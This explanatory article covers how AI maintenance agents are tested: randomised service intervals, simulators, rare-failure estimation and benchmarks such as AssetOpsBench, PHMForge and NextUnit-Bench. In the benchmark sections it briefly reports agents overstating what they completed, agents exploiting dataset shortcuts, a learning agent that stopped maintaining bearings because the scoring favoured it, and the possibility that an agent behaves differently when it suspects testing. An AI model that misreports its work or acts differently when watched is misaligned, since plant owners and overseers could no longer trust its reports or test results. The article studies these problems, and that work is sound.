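The most direct remedy is to create the missing records. Nordland advises adding some randomness to any policy a company deploys, so that later analysts can improve on it. For example, maintenance software could schedule each service at random, with an 80% chance of the due date, a 10% chance of one month late and a 10% chance of two months late. If the software stores those probabilities with the work order, nobody has to estimate them afterwards. Since no option has a probability below 10%, the weight on any single decision is at most 10.

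Engineers have long done something similar without the randomness. GlobalSpec's *Applied Reliability-Centered Maintenance* describes "age exploration", the systematic study of how long parts can last in service. The US Navy lengthened many submarine overhaul intervals in the early 1980s. Reliabilityweb reports that most of the components that later showed no wear-out had previously been on intervals half as long. If the Navy had kept the old intervals, it would have had no data on those components in the second half of the new ones.

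Postponing maintenance can be worth the cost because it can reveal more about how long a unit lasts. De Jonge, Dijkstra and Romeijnders (2015), in *Cost benefits of postponing time-based maintenance under lifetime distribution uncertainty*, point out that every maintenance action adds information about unit lifetimes, and that the usual ways of planning under uncertainty ignore this. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni's scheduling method starts with a short exploration phase and then sets an interval.

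The invented fleet that wears out (shape 3, scale 5 years) shows what an experiment might cost. The crew overhauls all 200 pumps every year. Suppose the owner picks 20 at random and overhauls them only after two years:

| Over two years, for the 20 pumps | Overhaul every year | One overhaul, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Overhauls | 40 | 20 |
| Cost of overhauls | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected failures | 0.32 | 1.28 |
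| Expected cost of failures | $16,000 | $64,000 |
| Total | $216,000 | $164,000 |

The experiment saves an expected $52,000. The owner would learn little from the failures alone, since there is a 28% chance that none of the 20 pumps fails. But when the crew opens the pumps, it can measure two years of wear, which no earlier record contains. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large difference in average wear, as with the random inspections described earlier.

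Small variations in service timing give information only about small changes, so services done one or two months late can't show what happens after a two-year delay. The owner has to extend the interval in steps and wait at each one for slow damage to appear. Doing some services early is safer, but it gives no information about machines that have run past the limit.

Technicians should be free to refuse a delay for a pump that looks bad. As in a randomised rollout, that pump still counts in its randomly assigned group, so the software has to record each refusal.

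The main objection is risk. An owner can accept one more seized pump at $50,000, but should not randomly delay the test of a relief valve that protects people, or the inspection of a helicopter's gearbox, to find out how long it can wait. Khan and colleagues note that in high-stakes settings, cost or ethics can rule out random decisions. For such equipment, evidence about longer intervals has to come from test rigs and parts crews have already removed. If that evidence is weak, the agent should keep to the existing limit.

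## Tests in simulated plants and on benchmarks

A simulator is a program that calculates how equipment would respond to each decision. Engineers can use it to repeatedly try decisions they shouldn't experiment with in a real plant, such as delaying the test of a relief valve. They usually call a simulator a digital twin when its owner keeps updating it with readings from one machine or plant.

### Years of wear in hours

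Simulated equipment wears as fast as the computer can calculate. In *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), a trained agent made 8,000 maintenance decisions for a simulated fleet of bearings in about nine seconds. A language model is slower, but if it needs a minute for each weekly review of a plant, it can get through five simulated years in a little over four hours.

In a simulation, testers can also trigger faults on demand. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant for testing language-model agents, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps that each have a standby. Its 20 scenarios each include one or more faults, and a real plant could take decades to produce them all. If no agent intervenes, the simulated plant stops in 18 of the scenarios, and losses total $399,000 compared with fault-free running.

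A simulator can show both potential outcomes for the same machine, which no real plant can. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a simulated electronics factory that draws all its chance events before a run starts. An agent's decisions change the consequences of those events but not the events themselves. The tester can replay a run up to any period, change one decision and see what follows. In one example, assembling four monitors one period later makes the delivery late and incurs a penalty.

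Using the same chance events for both policies also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a plant's yearly cost has a standard deviation of $100,000 under either the agent or the crew. With separate chance events, the difference between the two costs has a standard deviation of $141,000. If shared events give the costs a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to $45,000, and a tenth as many runs give the same precision.

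The accounts at the end of a run still have to include the condition of the equipment. Wodecki and colleagues measure profit as the change in cash, plus unpaid customer bills, plus the resale value of the stock. This formula omits the condition of the production lines, so an agent that skipped repairs in the last weeks would probably show a higher profit. For the same reason, the neglected pumps needed a charge for wear.

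### Two ways to find rare failures

Even a fast simulation can still miss rare failures. Suppose a simulated pump under the agent has a one in 100,000 chance of seizing within a year of its overhaul. In 4,000 simulated pump-years, there is a 96% chance of seeing no seizures.

Importance splitting reaches such failures in stages. The tester divides the path to failure into levels, such as 40%, 60% and 80% of the wear that makes a pump seize. Whenever a run reaches a level, the program saves the state of the simulated pump. It then starts new runs from the saved states, with new random events, and spends no more time on runs that stayed far from failure. With 1,000 runs per stage, the results might be:

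| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reached the next level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to 40% worn | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 40% to 60% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 60% to 80% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% to seizure | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

The probability of seizure is the product of the shares:

0.1 × 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

If the stages were independent, this estimate would have a standard error of about 28%, and plain simulation would need 1.3 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because runs that start from the same saved pump resemble each other. Running in parallel, 100 copies of the language model that takes a minute per weekly review would finish the 4,000 runs in at most a day and a half and the 1.3 million in about 15 months.

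Splitting works well only if the levels lie on the way to the failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the tester puts the levels. A pump that breaks suddenly because a valve slammed shut never passes through the wear levels, so splitting makes that failure no easier to find. Other failures depend on unlikely timing. For example, a plant might lose cooling only if the standby pump fails during the few hours when a crew is repairing the main one. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that earlier ways of setting levels automatically are ineffective for such failures and proposes one that takes timers into account.

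Engineers who test self-driving cars already use a version called subset simulation. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of that work, names the huge number of things that can vary in a traffic scene as a key limitation. A plant with hundreds of valves and sensors has the same problem.

In adversarial search, a person or a program looks for failures directly by repeatedly changing the simulated conditions to make the agent do worse. Suppose the tester finds that a process agent sometimes overheats a reactor when one cooling pump is out of service, the load is high and the river is warm. The tester simulates 100 days with this combination, and the agent fails on 20 of them. If the combination occurs on one day in 10,000, the agent will fail in this way about once in 50,000 days, or once in 137 years at one plant. A vendor with 500 such plants should expect three or four of these failures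 a year.

Without the one-in-10,000 figure, the tester would know that the agent can fail but not how often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) separates searching for individual failures, which it calls falsification, from estimating how often they occur. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may not have tried every dangerous combination.

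A good agent fails so rarely that the search program has little information about where to look for failures. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by learning where weaker versions of the same agent failed. They then tested the finished agent mostly in similar situations and weighted the results to correct for this selection. In simulated driving, this method found failures far faster than random testing.

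Language models add another source of rare failures because they can answer the same request differently each time. An agent might cancel a relief valve's test once in 100,000 identical requests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates such probabilities for a fixed prompt by sampling from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then reweighting the results. This is importance sampling again, but the tester can choose the sampling distribution instead of relying on whatever the crew did in old maintenance records.

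### Failures that nobody programmed

A simulator contains only the failure modes that someone put into it. If the designers of the Super Puma gearbox had simulated it, they would presumably have included their mistaken assumption about flaking, and importance splitting would have given a precise but wrong failure rate.

Comparing the simulator with field data partly answers this objection. The owner can take records that the modellers didn't use for tuning, run the crew's recorded decisions through the simulator, and check whether it reproduces the failures, readings and energy use that followed. This should expose errors in common behaviour, such as a simulated pump that vibrates too little.

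Comparing a simulator with plant records won't reveal that the simulator lacks a rare failure. Five years of records from 200 pumps would probably contain none of the one-in-10,000 fires, so a simulator without fires would still match them.

The comparison also covers only the conditions that the crew allowed. If the crew overhauls 200 pumps every year, the records show only how often pumps fail in their first year. A simulator with a wear-out curve of shape 3 and one with shape 2 could both match the expected 1.6 failures. Without overhauls, the first would predict 200 failures by the end of year five and the second only 40. Wear measurements from test rigs and removed parts could help decide between them.

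Some designs use a simulator as a safeguard as well as a test. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a set of rules or a simulation checks every recovery action a language model proposes before the plant carries it out. The OperAItor project compares several such checks, including a digital twin. If the twin uses the same equations as the simulated plant that produces the score, the test will overstate how well the safeguard would work in a real plant, where the twin's errors matter.

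An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, in which case good results in a simulator would be weak evidence of how it will behave in a real plant.

### AssetOpsBench and PHMForge

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Most benchmarks for maintenance agents use questions about recorded data and have no simulated plant that responds to the answers.

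The 141 tasks in AssetOpsBench concern four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. The agent can consult 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. In one task, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for a particular week. The chiller had been switched off, so the agent should say that the data can't support a forecast. Another language model compares the agent's work with an expert's description of a good answer and judges whether the agent completed the task, found the right data and verified the result.

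GPT-4.1, the best model in the original comparison, completed 65% of the tasks. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66% when Patel and colleagues let its component agents ask for clarification. An automated review of about 881 runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. In a plant, such an agent might mark a work order as done when it wasn't. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

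The scores also depend heavily on how the agent gets its data. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose company develops a graph database, used an earlier release of the benchmark with 139 of the tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to between 82% and 83% when it could query the records as a graph of linked machines, sensors and events. Hand-written rules with no language model reached 99%, though they were tailored to these tasks and a different program scored their answers. Much of the benchmark therefore seems to test finding and counting records, a skill planners need, but a different one from knowing when to overhaul a pump.

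PHMForge is closer to engineering. In Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PHMForge*, the agent has 39 software tools, such as vibration analysers and programs that predict remaining life. Its 99 tasks cover eight classes of equipment, including bearings, jet engines and batteries:

| Type of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Assess the health of an engine | 39 |
| Predict remaining life | 20 |
| Classify a fault | 20 |
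| Apply safety rules | 13 |
| Weigh costs against benefits | 7 |

Each task is scored pass or fail against a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 64.6%. Without the specialised tools, Opus 4.6 passed only 25%. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order. Both models have since had stronger successors.

Agents completed 84.1% of tasks on familiar equipment but only 42.7% when they had to move from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. A vendor's score on pumps may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will handle compressors. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some reference answers come from the same algorithms that the agent can call. An agent can pass those tasks by repeating its tools' output, even where that output would be wrong for real equipment.

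### NextUnit-Bench

Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, test whether an agent can build a prediction program that works on machines it has never seen. Their NextUnit-Bench, published in November, uses 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries, wind turbines and trucks. They divide these into 58 folds. In each fold, the agent can study some machines while the others stay hidden. (Three datasets have no separate machines, so whole operating conditions stay hidden instead.)

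The agent has two hours per fold. It must deliver a working program, which the evaluators then run on the hidden machines. If E is the program's error and B is the average error of two simple, untuned models, the score is

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

A score of 50 means that the agent halved the baseline's error. Anything worse than the baseline counts as zero, which hides how bad the worst programs are. Chen and colleagues therefore also report scores that can fall to −100:

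| Agent | Average score | Average if scores can fall to −100 | Runs worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 33.8 | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 37.7 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 30.9 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 17.5 | 20.7% |

The best agent removed 43% of the baseline's error on average, but nearly one in ten of its runs did worse than the baseline. When the scoring penalizes bad programs, Kimi K3 moves ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although the gap is within the noise. Bad programs would matter to a plant's owner because the plant has to use whichever program it gets. An agent's average over 24 datasets is stable across repeats of the whole benchmark, but its score on any one dataset can change by over 30 points between runs, and an owner with one type of machine faces that larger variation.

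These results are still strong. Conventional software that automatically searches for a good model scored at most 18.7. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra implement 20 published methods on four of the datasets, and only six of the 30 implementations beat the agent's own design.

#### Why published accuracies didn't carry over

A scoring convention can make prediction errors look smaller than they are. Papers on a popular set of simulated jet engines usually cap an engine's remaining life at 125 cycles, so an engine with 200 cycles left counts as having 125. With this cap, three of four reimplemented methods had errors of 14 to 19 cycles, close to the published ones. When the methods had to predict the true remaining life of the same engines, all four had errors of 31 to 37 cycles. An owner who planned overhauls from the published figures would expect about half the real error.

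The gap was larger for one set of bearings. Three published methods had reported accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%, but they reached 58% to 67% when whole bearings were held out for testing, which is how Chen and colleagues understood the papers to describe the split. The exact original split wasn't available, so part of the gap may come from dividing the data differently.

#### Shortcuts that hidden machines share

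Testing on hidden machines doesn't prevent every shortcut. In a dataset on air-handling units, the experimenters had introduced faults into all the units on the same schedule, so an agent could predict the fault from the time of a reading. Most of the leading agents used this shortcut. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

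Maintenance policies can leave similar traces. One of the 24 tasks is to predict Backblaze's disk failures a week ahead. Backblaze counts some drives as failed when it replaces them after a warning, so an agent can probably gain part of its score by learning when Backblaze replaces drives.

### Language models above diagnostic tools

Many plants already have specialised software that diagnoses faults, and a vendor may offer a language model that reads its output along with other evidence. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested whether adding such a model helps. Seven language models diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, choosing among six conditions. They first received only the plant's readings, then also the diagnosis from a simple statistical program trained on similar runs.

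| Who makes the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the program's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| The same, told to weigh both sources | 76.1% |
| The same, also reminded of its own first diagnosis | 72.2% |
| Diagnostic program alone | 83.3% |
| Whichever of the two is right, chosen with hindsight | 92.8% |

The combination scored nearly 13 points higher than the language model alone, a gain that a vendor could advertise. But it scored about six points lower than the diagnostic program alone, so an owner who already has that program would do worse by adding the model. The last row shows that the program and the model made different mistakes, so a better way of combining them could have outperformed both.

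The models mostly erred by ignoring good advice. In 295 cases the program was right and the model's first diagnosis was wrong, and the model failed to correct itself in 140 of them. In 99 cases the model's first diagnosis was right and the program was wrong, and the model gave up its diagnosis in only 15. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them but kept only a quarter of its own correct diagnoses when the program was wrong.

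The loss may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Kim chose a program that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, and the main test used a low setting for reasoning effort. With more reasoning, four of the models became more accurate on their own, but the loss didn't clearly shrink. In 22 comparisons on bearing data, the combination was clearly better than its stronger component once, clearly worse three times and not clearly different in the other 18. Owners should at least ask vendors how the combination compares with its stronger component.

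### Whether a leaderboard predicts later performance

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the public ranking in a competition with 149 registered teams predicted the ranking on hidden tasks about other kinds of equipment. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the track that tested planning and −0.13 in the track that tested execution. In the execution track, the leading team's score fell from 72.7% on the public tasks to 45.5% on the hidden ones, while two other teams' scores rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

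These changes are less dramatic than they look, because each stage had only 11 tasks. The leader went from eight correct to five, and the other two went from five to seven. If an agent can do 60% of such tasks, its score has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. All teams also had to use the same language model, which probably made the real differences between their agents small. The execution result therefore mainly suggests that 11 tasks are too few to rank similar agents.

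The scoring also contained a scaling error. The organisers meant one component to count for 10% of the score but entered it on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting this would have swapped the top two teams.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper from June, propose to judge rankings by their predictive validity, meaning the correlation between an agent's rank on the benchmark and its rank on something new. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

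- Hold back some of the tasks at random.
- Rank the agents on some kinds of equipment and test them on another, such as chillers first and then hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks without changing their meaning, for example by renaming a chiller or adding irrelevant details.

They also propose a score that subtracts points from agents whose rank or results vary a lot. They report no new experiments and say the existing evidence is too limited to confirm their position. They promise to publish a refutation if their criteria fail, for instance if rankings transfer well.

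All three tests compare one set of benchmark tasks with another. An owner wants to know whether the score predicts failures, which is much harder to test. A trial would need, say, ten agents with different scores, each maintaining many machines for years. With the sturdy pumps, just detecting a doubled failure rate takes about 4,500 machine-years for each agent, and the vendors would replace all ten long before the trial ended. Measuring wear on opened machines would give an answer sooner.

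### From a correct answer to a good decision

Even if a score carried over perfectly to new equipment, it would measure only the quality of the agent's answers, and a correct diagnosis doesn't settle what to do. If an agent correctly reports damage to a bearing's outer ring, the plant must still choose between stopping today and waiting for the next planned shutdown. That choice depends on the standby pump, the spare parts and the cost of lost production.

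A more accurate estimate can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a bearing has 100 days left, and the plant has planned shutdowns in 30 and 120 days. The plant replaces the bearing at the first shutdown if its estimated life is less than 120 days. One agent estimates 125 days, so the plant waits and the bearing seizes, which costs $50,000. Another estimates 60 days, so the plant replaces the bearing for $5,000. The first agent's error is 25 days and the second's is 40, so a benchmark that scores average error would rank the first agent higher.

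The tests differ in what a mistake costs the agent:

| Test | What the agent delivers | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | An answer or a plan | A lower grade |
| PHMForge | A prediction, a classification or a recommendation | A failed task |
| NextUnit-Bench | A prediction program | A larger error on hidden machines |
| Kim's test | A diagnosis | A wrong answer |
| OperAItor | Actions in a running plant | Money lost when the plant stops |
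| Lee and colleagues' bearing fleet | A maintenance schedule | A penalty when a bearing fails, possibly thousands of decisions later |

The seven cost-benefit tasks in PHMForge resemble maintenance decisions, but the benchmark does not carry out the agent's recommendations and observe the results. OperAItor penalizes agents for the consequences of their actions, but it tests how an agent handles faults, not whether the agent prevented them with maintenance months earlier.

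### A test that charges for late failures

Lee and colleagues penalize late failures in a simulated fleet of six bearings, although their agents aren't language models. The bearings wear according to records from real run-to-failure tests. At each of 8,000 steps, a crew can renew one bearing at a cost of 25. A running bearing costs 1 per step, and a failure brings a penalty of between 100 and 10,000.

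One learning agent almost stopped maintaining the bearings. At the four lower penalties, its cost exactly matches a policy of never doing any maintenance. A planning program that wasn't allowed any failures cost more at those penalties:

| Penalty per failure | Never maintaining | Planner without failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 49,176 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 | 49,176 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 49,176 |
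| 10,000 | 67,534 | 49,176 |

The agent that does nothing looks cheap because failed bearings have no operating cost and the accounting leaves out lost production. Without maintenance, all six bearings have failed by step 2,803, and together they run for only 16% of the possible time. Nearly all of the planner's cost of 49,176 comes from operating the bearings, and its 49 renewals account for only 1,225. If each running bearing earned twice its operating cost, the planner would make a profit of about 46,700, while the agent that does nothing would make at most 7,534 before any penalties.

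Lee and colleagues suggest a second plausible but unproven cause, that the agent discounts future costs. At its discount rate, a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. But a much lower discount rate hardly changed the agent's behaviour, which fits the accounting explanation better. They also kept whichever version of the agent had the lowest total cost, and at most of these penalties, total cost is lower when the bearings are left to fail.

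The rule-based policy in the comparison is a weak baseline. It never let a bearing fail, but its cost of 231,336 implies that it renewed a bearing at 7,639 of the 8,000 steps, which no real crew would do. All the agents could see each bearing's true remaining life or condition, so the test includes no hidden degradation.

*InfraLib* (2024), a simulator of infrastructure maintenance, uses more sensible baselines. Its components deteriorate along Weibull curves, and the agent can wait, inspect, repair or replace within a budget. One baseline does nothing, and another inspects each component every five steps and repairs those close to failure.

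Language-model agents have faced delayed consequences in other simulated businesses. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five agents each ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four did worse than a rule-based program. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a start-up for a simulated year, and only three of 12 models consistently ended with more than their starting $200,000.

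A similar test for maintenance could build on existing simulators. Wodecki and colleagues list one called SimPROCESD, which scores maintenance and production policies by net production profit, so a failed machine loses money while it is idle. A language-model agent could run such a plant for several simulated years, with wear that shows only partly in the readings and a final charge based on the condition of every machine.
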